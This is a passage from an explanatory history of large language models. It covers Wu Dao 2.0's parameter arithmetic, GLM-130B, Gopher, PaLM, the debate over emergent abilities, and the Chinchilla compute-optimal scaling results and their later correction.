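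Dividing 1.75 trillion by 480 gives about 3.6 billion, the size of one full set of experts (one from every layer that has them). If the experts replaced the dense model's feed-forward parts, the other 1.2 billion of its 4.8 billion parameters are attention and embeddings, which every token uses.

These numbers fit a typical transformer fairly well. Feed-forward parts normally hold two-thirds of the parameters in the layers, which would be 3.2 billion here and give a total of 1.54 trillion. To reach 1.75 trillion, they must hold about three-quarters, so either they were somewhat wider than usual or the 4.8 billion figure is imprecise.

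The group did not give the number of experts per token. Switch Transformer uses one, and FastMoE's own tests used two.

| | One expert per token | Two experts per token | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 175 billion |
| Expert parameters used | 3.6 billion | 7.3 billion | none |
| Active parameters | 4.8 billion | 8.4 billion | 175 billion |
| Share of the total | 0.27% | 0.48% | 100% |
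| FLOP per token | about 10 billion | about 17 billion | about 350 billion |

Both estimates assume that each expert was as large as the feed-forward part it replaced. In the FastMoE test, the researchers halved the width of the experts. If they had done the same here, 480 experts would have given far fewer than 1.75 trillion parameters.

Training compute is harder to estimate because the team never published the number of training tokens, but the amount of text sets an upper limit for a single pass. A Chinese character takes up three bytes and an English token about four, so the 2.9 terabytes of text contain at most about 850 billion tokens. If we round this up to a trillion to allow for images, the compute rule gives 3 to 5 × 10²² FLOP, between a tenth and a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Few labs at the time used all the text they had, so the true figure is probably lower, unless the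 model went through the data several times.

### What "ten times GPT-3" measured

The comparison came from BAAI, and much of the press repeated it without noting that the two models were of different kinds. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called Wu Dao "roughly ten times the size" of GPT-3 and seemingly capable of everything GPT-3 could do and more. It also described the model as "trained on 1.75 trillion parameters", which confuses parameters with training data. Du was more careful, warning that "Numbers don't tell a full story".

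Wu Dao 2.0 does need ten times as much storage as GPT-3. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 3.5 terabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. The size mattered because BAAI did not want to pay to host the full model. According to Tang, partner companies copied it onto hard disks and took it away.

For other purposes, the figure of 1.75 trillion parameters is close to arbitrary. With 48 experts instead of 480, the same design would have had about as many parameters as GPT-3, and with 960 it would have had twenty times as many as GPT-3. The arithmetic per token would have been nearly the same with 48, 480 or 960 experts. Wu Dao 2.0's lead over Switch-C is equivalent to the parameters in about 40 of its 480 experts.

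In the Switch results from the previous section, adding experts helped as much as making the underlying dense model 3 to 14 times larger. Applying those factors to 4.8 billion parameters suggests, as a rough guess, that Wu Dao 2.0 would match a dense model of 14 to 67 billion. This assumes that BAAI trained its model as thoroughly as Google trained the Switch models, and there is no evidence either way. Even at the top of that range, Wu Dao 2.0 would fall well short of GPT-3, except perhaps in recalling facts, where sparse models do better than their number of active parameters suggests.

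### What the team published, and its own doubts

The team published a lot about the smaller models, and the code and papers for FastMoE, GLM and CogView are public. Tang counted more than 20 models released under the Wu Dao name, several of them open to outside users. For the full model, the team published no paper, loss curve, training token count or table of scores. Some of the code stayed private because it ran only on the supercomputer. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of a group that builds open-source language models, told Tang on the podcast that researchers in the West had struggled to get details.

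In *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*, the host, Craig Smith, asked Tang how Wu Dao's performance compared with that of GPT-3 and DALL·E, and how meaningful the parameter count was. Tang cited CogView's results for the comparison with DALL·E. He said his team had not made the comparison with GPT-3 because it could not get access to OpenAI's API, the paid service through which outsiders use the model.

That explains why the team ran no tests of its own on GPT-3, but not why there is no comparison at all. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's scores on dozens of public tests, and the team could have run the full Wu Dao model on those. Perhaps it did and the results were poor, or perhaps nobody thought it worth the computer time on a machine as unusual as Sunway, but the record doesn't show which.

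Wu Dao 2.0's developers were franker about mixture-of-experts models than BAAI was in its publicity. In July 2021, six weeks after the launch, Tang told Zeta Alpha that adding parameters through experts was "not guaranteed" to improve performance. Jiaao He added that the general ability of such models was "still unclear". Tang also said that most of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated was incorrect, and that his own team's models had the same problem. By 2022, his group at Tsinghua KEG was writing that mixture-of-experts models perform worse than dense models of the same scale.

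### BaGuaLu and 174 trillion parameters

The same circle of researchers later built BaGuaLu, a system for training mixture-of-experts models on the whole of the new Sunway supercomputer. The 2022 paper introducing it reports training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. It also claims the "capability" to train one with 174 trillion, which it says rivals the number of synapses in a human brain.

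Later accounts made the claim stronger. *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, an article by Ma, Zhai and other members of the Tsinghua team in a Chinese engineering journal, states outright that they trained a model with 174 trillion parameters. GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs*, a survey of Chinese models, says BAAI "released" the 14.5-trillion-parameter version, as if it were a finished product.

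Tang's account suggests something much more limited. He said on the podcast that in June 2021 the team had already trained a model with 100 trillion parameters, probably as part of the same work, but had stopped before the loss settled. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said. Measuring training speed requires only enough steps to time them.

The machine was fast enough for a serious training run. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, it could have done all the arithmetic of GPT-3's training in under four days. If the team had trained a large model for a week or two and then tested it, the result would have been much more valuable than the record. The team instead reported a speed and a size, neither of which shows how well the model predicted text. The comparisons with GPT-3 and with synapses are both weak because they count idle parameters.

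### Dense models elsewhere in China

Other Chinese groups were building dense models larger than GPT-3 at the same time. Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, who reviewed 26 Chinese models for GovAI, include two of these larger models: Huawei's PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, and Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, with 245 billion. They date both to within a year of GPT-3, though Yuan 1.0 did not appear until autumn 2021. Baidu followed that December with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which has 260 billion parameters.

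| Model | Builder and date | Total parameters | Active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, April 2021 | 207 billion | 207 billion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI, June 2021 | 1,750 billion | 5 to 8 billion (estimate) |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, autumn 2021 | 245 billion | 245 billion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, December 2021 | 260 billion | 260 billion |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua, summer 2022 | 130 billion | 130 billion |

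Of the models in the table, Wu Dao 2.0 has by far the most parameters and does by far the least arithmetic per token. Ding and Xiao used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, on the grounds that performance improves predictably with scale. The proxy makes some sense for the dense models. If it included the sparse ones, BaGuaLu, whose parameter count comes from a speed test, would rank as the best model in China.

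Even among dense models it can go wrong, as the last row of the table turned out to show.

### GLM-130B

In December 2021 Tang's group at Tsinghua decided to build a dense model for both Chinese and English and to give it away. GPT-3 was closed to most of the world and worked mainly in English. In its post, the group distinguishes the project from Wu Dao 2.0, which it describes as a sparse model "rather than a dense one as GPT-3".

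The researchers chose 130 billion parameters to suit the hardware that users would have. The parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 40-gigabyte GPUs. A model as large as GPT-3 would not have fit.

Tsinghua KEG reported early problems in training a later model at the scale of 100 billion parameters, including random hardware failures, exploding gradients, unexpected memory use and many software bugs. The group said it had "significantly underestimated" the difficulty and found the work quite different from training a 10-billion-parameter model. This would be surprising from a group that had announced a 1.75-trillion-parameter model the year before, unless that model was much closer to a 10-billion-parameter model in how hard it was to train. The finding therefore gives some independent support to the estimate of 5 to 8 billion active parameters.

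The successful run started on 6 May 2022 on 96 of these eight-GPU servers. Zhipu.AI, a start-up that Tang and his team had founded to develop uses for Wu Dao, paid for them. By 3 July the model had trained on just over 400 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese. The compute rule puts that at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the same as GPT-3 and at least six times the estimate for Wu Dao 2.0. This implies that the GPUs ran at about a quarter of their top speed, which is at the low end for large models but believable.

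| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 (175 billion) | PaLM (540 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, school and professional subjects, five examples | 44.8% | 43.9% | |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 80.2% | 76.2% | 77.9% |

GLM-130B roughly ties GPT-3 on MMLU with three-quarters of the parameters and the same training compute. Its LAMBADA result looks better than it is. GLM-130B fills in blanks and has a special marker for short ones, which probably hints to the model that only a short piece of text is missing. GPT-3 had a similar hint only in its few-shot test, where it scored 86.4%.

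In Chinese, the group compared GLM-130B with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which has twice as many parameters. GLM-130B scored 24% higher on seven datasets from CLUE, a standard set of Chinese language tests, and 13% higher on five from a companion set. Part of the gap may come from the training method, because the group spent 5% of GLM-130B's training on 70 collections of tasks with written instructions, which is good preparation for zero-shot tests like these. The group excluded the Chinese test datasets from those collections, so the comparison between the two finished models is fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

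The group published these as intermediate results and thought the model was still undertrained. It read DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published that spring, as implying that a model with 130 billion parameters should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as GLM-130B had been. The group was looking for sponsors to pay for the rest of the training. It also planned to use GLM-130B, which was 27 times the size of Wu Dao 2.0's base model, as the base for a new mixture-of-experts model with trillions of parameters.

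BAAI itself moved to models with far fewer parameters. The Aquila language models in Wu Dao 3.0, released in June 2023, had 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. They are dense, so even the smaller one does about as much arithmetic per token as the 1.75-trillion-parameter model probably did.

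## Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher and PaLM: what more size bought

Between October 2021 and April 2022, three groups announced dense models much larger than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA built Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion, and Google built PaLM with 540 billion. Because these models are dense, unlike Wu Dao 2.0, their sizes are directly comparable with GPT-3's.

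| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Megatron-Turing NLG | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 530 billion | 540 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 270 billion | about 780 billion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 76.2% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 77.9% |
| MMLU, few-shot | 43.9% | 60.0% | | above 60% |

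The compute figure for Megatron-Turing NLG comes from the compute rule, because its developers gave no total. PaLM's token count comes from applying the same rule in reverse to the compute that Wei and colleagues list for the model.

PaLM used eight times as much computation in training as GPT-3 and scored 1.7 points higher on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. Gopher scored lower than GPT-3 on LAMBADA but 16 points higher on MMLU, an exam covering 57 school and professional subjects, so size alone can't explain both results.

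### Megatron-Turing NLG: three times GPT-3

In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) put the memory needed for training at 20 bytes per parameter, or more than 10 terabytes in total. Each copy of the model filled 280 GPUs in 35 servers. Each server held three of the model's 105 layers, and its eight GPUs split each layer between them, as in Megatron-LM. Between servers, where communication is slower, the team used pipeline parallelism, in which each server did its part of the calculation and passed the result to the next.

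A pipeline wastes time on each batch because the last servers are idle at the start and the first servers are idle at the end. The team therefore split each batch into small pieces and fed them in one after another. With M pieces and S stages, the pipeline runs at M / (M + S − 1) of full speed, so 35 stages and 140 pieces give 80%. On 420 servers, one training step took 44.4 seconds and covered about 3.9 million tokens. At that pace, the full run would take about five weeks.

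The table compares few-shot scores with those of GPT-3. Smith and colleagues used the number of examples OpenAI had chosen for GPT-3 without searching for a better one, which may have lowered their model's scores slightly.

| Test | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 86.4% | 87.2% | 0.8 |
| PIQA, everyday physical knowledge | 82.3% | 83.2% | 0.9 |
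| RACE-h, high-school reading exams | 46.8% | 47.9% | 1.1 |
| Winogrande, ambiguous pronouns | 77.7% | 78.9% | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag, what happens next | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1 |
| WiC, same word in two sentences | 55.3% | 58.5% | 3.2 |
| ANLI round 2, does one sentence follow | 34.0% | 39.6% | 5.6 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions on a passage | 77.5% | 84.8% | 7.3 |

On half of these tests, three times the parameters and 2.7 times the compute raised scores by about one point. The gains on BoolQ were much larger. Megatron-Turing NLG made a third fewer errors than GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, and with no examples it scored 78.2% to GPT-3's 60.5%. On ANLI, where guessing gives 33%, GPT-3 was barely above chance. Megatron-Turing NLG was clearly above chance but far short of the best fine-tuned system's 51.4%.

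GPT-3's 55.3% on WiC comes from the development set. Wei and colleagues point out that it scored 49.4% on the official test, no better than guessing. The larger model's 58.5% could also be lower on the official test.

Smith and colleagues also used HANS, a test built to catch models that judge whether one sentence implies another by counting shared words. Megatron-Turing NLG scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt, close to guessing, and 73.2% with several. GPT-2 stayed near 50% regardless of the number of examples. The larger model made better use of the prompt, but the comparison leaves out GPT-3, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the last tripling in size.

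### Gopher: which tasks gained from size

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of size more cleanly in *Scaling Language Models*. They trained six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, each for 300 billion tokens on the same text. They scored all six on 152 tasks and compared Gopher, the largest, with the best of the other five, usually the 7.1-billion-parameter model.

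Gopher did no better than the smaller model on 16 of the tasks. In relative terms, its score was up to 25% higher on 57 tasks and more than 25% higher on 79. The largest gains were in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. On RACE-h the score rose from 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, to 71.6%. On a task about identifying figures of speech it rose from 16.8% to 52.7%.

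Greater size helped least with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. Gopher did worse than a smaller model on abstract algebra, high-school mathematics and a task that involves working out when events happened. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

Their measure is relative, which exaggerates part of this contrast. A rise from 20% to 26% counts as a 30% improvement, while a rise from 80% to 88% counts as 10%. Rae and colleagues acknowledge that common-sense tasks show modest gains largely because the small models already did well on them. The mathematics results are harder to explain this way, because scores there sometimes fell.

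In FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, a model must label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Larger models were steadily better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, but no better at telling refuted claims from those that lacked evidence. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply.

Larger models were more likely to continue a toxic prompt with toxic text, though this effect levelled off at around 7.1 billion parameters. They were also better at recognising toxic comments. With 20 examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the smallest models did no better than chance. Gender bias showed no consistent trend with size.

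Gopher beat the best published language-model result on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one. On RACE-h it scored 71.6%, against 47.9% for Megatron-Turing NLG, which is almost twice as large, though Smith and colleagues note that Gopher used a different prompt format. Books also made up 27% of Gopher's training text, against 16% for GPT-3, and DeepMind tuned the mixture to improve scores on later tasks. Rae and colleagues credit both scale and data for Gopher's performance.

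DeepMind's six models include none between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a 39-fold gap. The results can therefore show that an ability appeared somewhere in that range, but not where or how suddenly.

### PaLM and chain-of-thought prompting

Google trained PaLM in three sizes: 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the 62-billion-parameter model took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3, because it had about a third as many parameters but was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Yet Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which it beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model designed for conversation, scored close to chance. They suggest that PaLM's training text, which had more code and more languages, and its splitting of numbers into single digits might be responsible. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because training enough models of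 that size would have cost too much.

The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did no better than guessing on WiC, but the 540-billion version beat chance. With prompting alone, the largest PaLM also set records on three tests of arithmetic reasoning, although size had helped Gopher least in mathematics.

Part of the reason is a change in how people prompted the models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt include worked steps as well as answers. Suppose the question is how many people are on a train with nine carriages of 40 seats, all full, and 25 people standing. An ordinary example gives only the answer, 385. A chain-of-thought example also shows that nine carriages of 40 seats hold 360 people, and that adding 25 makes 385. The model then tends to write out steps for the new question before answering it.

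Worked steps did not help small models. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require putting several facts together, they helped PaLM at 62 billion parameters but not at 8 billion. The same was true of word problems in several languages. For LaMDA, worked steps started to help on mathematical word problems at 68 billion parameters. This may be because a small model gets too many of the individual steps wrong, so a longer answer gives it more chances to fail.

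### Emergent abilities

By mid-2022 there were enough such cases for Wei and colleagues to name them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. As training compute increases, scores for such an ability stay near chance up to some scale and then climb well above it. Their survey lists the smallest model that showed each ability.

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Training compute, FLOP |
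|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher family | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from worked steps on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
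| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| WiC | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Arithmetic is the best-known example of a sudden improvement with size. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, no GPT-3 model beat guessing. Neither did the smaller Gopher models, but the largest scored more than 20% above chance.

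The scale at which an ability appears depends on the model and how it is trained. GPT-3 needed a fifth as many parameters as LaMDA for the same arithmetic. A model with only 40 million parameters could do eight-digit addition after researchers fine-tuned it to write out intermediate results, while the full GPT-3, prompted without worked steps, got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got a similar effect with 11 billion.

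The size at which a model appears to gain an ability also depends on the threshold used. Wei and colleagues say three-digit addition emerges in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but in OpenAI's own tests that model solved fewer than one in ten three-digit sums.

### Smooth and sudden gains in BIG-bench

Much of the evidence for emergence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that researchers from many institutions contributed. Its developers scored each task on how steadily models improved at it (linearity) and how abruptly (breakthroughness). Models improved steadily at answering simple factual questions drawn from the database Wikidata, but abruptly at modified arithmetic, a task that changes the usual rules of arithmetic.

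One formula for measuring a jump divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a family of models by the typical step in score between neighbouring sizes. The typical step is the square root of the median squared step. If six models score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, the range is 50 points and the typical step is 10, so the result is 5. If they score 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 60%, the range is 58 and the typical step is 1, so the result is 58. The formula does not account for how far apart the model sizes are, so a gradual improvement can get a high score in a family that skips from 13 to 175 billion parameters, as GPT-3's does.

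BIG-bench's developers noticed that the loss on a task often didn't jump when accuracy did. Wei and colleagues checked this on six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling as model size increased among the small models, whose accuracy was near zero or chance. Those models were improving in a way that accuracy didn't measure. Wei and colleagues added that this neither explained why accuracy jumped nor let anyone predict when it would.

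### The scoring-rule argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, the model must get all ten digits right. If the digits are independent, the chance of this is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

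| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model gets fewer digits wrong at every step, but if only perfect answers count, it seems unable to add and then suddenly able to. The chance of a perfect answer is e^(−L × loss), where L is the number of digits and the loss is the model's average error per digit. That chance can therefore rise steeply even when the loss shrinks smoothly as the model grows, and the rise can be steeper for longer answers.

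Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which is that the model gets a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but improvement was smooth when the same outputs were marked by the number of corrections needed to reach the right answer. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models had better accuracy than chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model that gets one question in a thousand right has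 about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also examined a published list of emergent abilities in BIG-bench. More than 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules, multiple-choice grade and exact match. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those two rules may also account for a large share of all BIG-bench results. Several of the jumps came from LaMDA and disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. Finally, they produced apparent emergent abilities in small image-recognition networks by applying an all-or-nothing scoring rule to performance that had improved smoothly.

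### Answers to it

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the published examples of emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models can't have such abilities. They couldn't query PaLM or Gopher, so their direct tests cover only the GPT-3 family. They also conceded that the best way to score a model depends on what people want from it. In arithmetic, for example, an accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, so exact match is the right score for that purpose, and the model does become useful suddenly.

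Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument in 2022. They agreed that giving credit only for perfect answers could hide steady progress, but pointed to multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU and WiC, where a model doesn't need to get a long string right. The Brier score result for LaMDA partly addresses that objection.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a contrary result. The researchers scored snapshots of models taken during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. All three changed abruptly once the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain value. If that holds up, the jump on these exams isn't an artefact of the scoring method, and loss predicts it better than parameter count does. It would also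 explain why a smaller model with better training can pass a threshold that a larger one misses, as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did.

The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others. One remaining sign of real jumps is that training runs repeated from different random starting points can produce results that fall into two separate groups instead of spreading around an average. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the view that the jumps are real. It cites an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and only then made much use of earlier text in its input.

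These findings concern changes during training, not jumps between model sizes. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so it and the smaller GPT-3 models would have passed such a point in the first 2% of their runs. The same reservation applies to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports discontinuities in miniature models and draws a parallel with GPT-3.

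Other work questions the concept of emergence itself. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if developers trained only large models, nobody would know that small ones fail, and no ability would look emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a proposal that emergent abilities result from larger models getting predictably better at using examples in a prompt and at following instructions. GPT-3's results fit this proposal reasonably well, since few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

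OpenAI's published figures for GPT-3 allow a rough check of the scoring-rule argument. The full model got 80% of three-digit sums right. If errors in each digit were independent, its accuracy per digit would be about 93%, and it should get about 75% of four-digit sums right. It actually got about 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is false and say the approximation still reproduces the general shape of the curves, but it evidently doesn't reproduce these numbers.

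The same arithmetic shows how fast the underlying skill improved. The 13-billion model got fewer than 10% of three-digit sums right, which implies less than 46% accuracy per digit. Going from there to 93% means that the loss on each digit fell at least tenfold. For the same increase in size, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts that the model's overall loss falls by about 18%. So even when each digit is scored separately, GPT-3 improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. The improvement may be smooth, but it is still steep, and the overall loss doesn't show it.

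### What a forecaster could predict

A forecaster in 2020 could have closely estimated the loss of a model ten times larger than any that existed. A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, and each skill makes up a small part of it. Addition hardly affects that average, because few web pages contain sums.

Schaeffer and colleagues advise anyone forecasting a particular ability to measure it with a continuous score or a very large test. This is practical for arithmetic, where one can measure per-digit accuracy in small models, extrapolate to larger ones, and calculate the chance of a fully correct answer. The method requires knowing in advance which ability to measure and having a score that gives partial credit for it.

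In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, parameter count, task and number of examples. The network explained about 95% of the variation in randomly held-out results. It explained 94% for emergent tasks, which they took as evidence that such tasks are harder to predict, though the difference is tiny. Modified arithmetic, one of BIG-bench's clearest cases of a sudden gain, was among the easiest tasks to predict.

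The test was an easy one, so the result counts against the idea of unpredictable abilities less than it seems to. The network's data often included results for the same model on the same task with a different number of examples, or showed another model family making the same jump. When Ye and colleagues held back all results for particular combinations of family and task, the figure fell to 86%. Scores were also harder to predict for larger models, which matter most to forecasters. The researchers thought that predicting a jump from a description of the task alone would remain difficult.

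Human predictions were not much better. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. A straight line between those two points reaches 60% in December 2022. Rae and colleagues reported a score of 60.0% for Gopher in December 2021, a year earlier.

Experts also misjudged which failures would last. GPT-3's developers suspected that its left-to-right design caused its failure on WiC, but PaLM overcame that failure with the same design. In 2022 the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still did no better than guessing on dozens of BIG-bench tasks, including chess and difficult mathematics, and the loss curves did not show which of these a larger model would solve.

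## Chinchilla: a smaller model trained on more text

In March 2022, three months after DeepMind described Gopher, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced another DeepMind model, Chinchilla. It has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Gopher. Training the two models took roughly the same compute, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the largest models of the time were far too big for the compute used to train them.

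### The question of the split

A lab usually knows how many chips it has and for how long, so its compute is fixed before training starts. It rarely has enough compute to train its largest model twice. By the compute rule, a fixed amount of compute fixes the product of parameters and training tokens, so the lab has to choose between a larger model and more training text.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into parameters, and developers did so. AI21 Labs trained its 178-billion-parameter model, Jurassic-1, on 300 billion tokens, the same number used for GPT-3 and Gopher.

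Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget.

The researchers trained each model size four times on different amounts of text, the largest 16 times the smallest, and recorded how the loss fell as training used more compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the model with the lowest loss. A line fitted through these models gives the best size for each compute budget.

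Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each, giving every model just enough tokens to use up the budget. The loss was high for models that were too small and for models so large that they got too little text. They fitted a parabola to the losses between these extremes and took its lowest point as the best size.

**A formula.** They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

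loss ≈ E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text. Minimizing the total for a given compute budget gives the best split between parameters and text.

| Source of the estimate | Best size grows as compute to the power | Tokens grow as compute to the power | Effect of ten times the compute |
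|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 and 3.2 times |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 and 3.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 and 1.9 times |

All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The training-curve method gives 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 400 million parameters and 21 for one with a trillion, hence the rule of thumb of 20. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on computer code and on C4, the web-text dataset that Google built for T5, and got almost the same exponents.

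"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also tested the two methods by training a model of each recommended size with 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's rule gave 4.7 billion parameters and the training-curve method gave 2.9 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### What was wrong with the formula's fit

The methods disagreed on the best model size for Gopher's compute. The formula gave about 40 billion parameters, while the training curves gave 67 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI traced the difference to a mistake. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot.

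When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got clearly different numbers from Hoffmann and colleagues. They found two causes:

- The program that fitted the formula had stopped before reaching the best answer. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the errors look small enough to stop. They confirmed this after the replication appeared.
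- The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a run of 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone inflates the penalty for too little text by 13%.

The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported a suspiciously narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Estimating it that precisely would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted both the other two methods and the way DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives about 20:

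loss ≈ 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The replication discredited one method's published numbers and supported the main result, but with wide uncertainty. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The corrected exponents show why parameters and tokens should grow together. If a lab makes its model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens, the size penalty falls by 0.35% and the text penalty rises by 0.37%. The swap therefore stops lowering the loss once the two penalties are about equal. Under Kaplan's fit, it kept lowering the loss until the text penalty was only a tenth of the size penalty.

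The fixed-budget method also has critics. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of uncertainty in scaling-law estimates, cites a paper in whose title Czech, Xu and colleagues allege "systematic biases" in the parabola fits.

The sizes of DeepMind's models are ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 of the models from their published dimensions. For every model, the usual formula gave fewer parameters than DeepMind had reported, by 7% on average. They could match most of the reported counts by assuming that attention has 5d² parameters per layer rather than 4d², where d is the width.

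The same adjustment works for Chinchilla, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The usual formula gives about 65 billion parameters, and the adjusted one gives 70 billion. The choice of formula hardly affects the rule, since Schaeffer and colleagues got a ratio of about 20 with both.

### What the rule gives for earlier models

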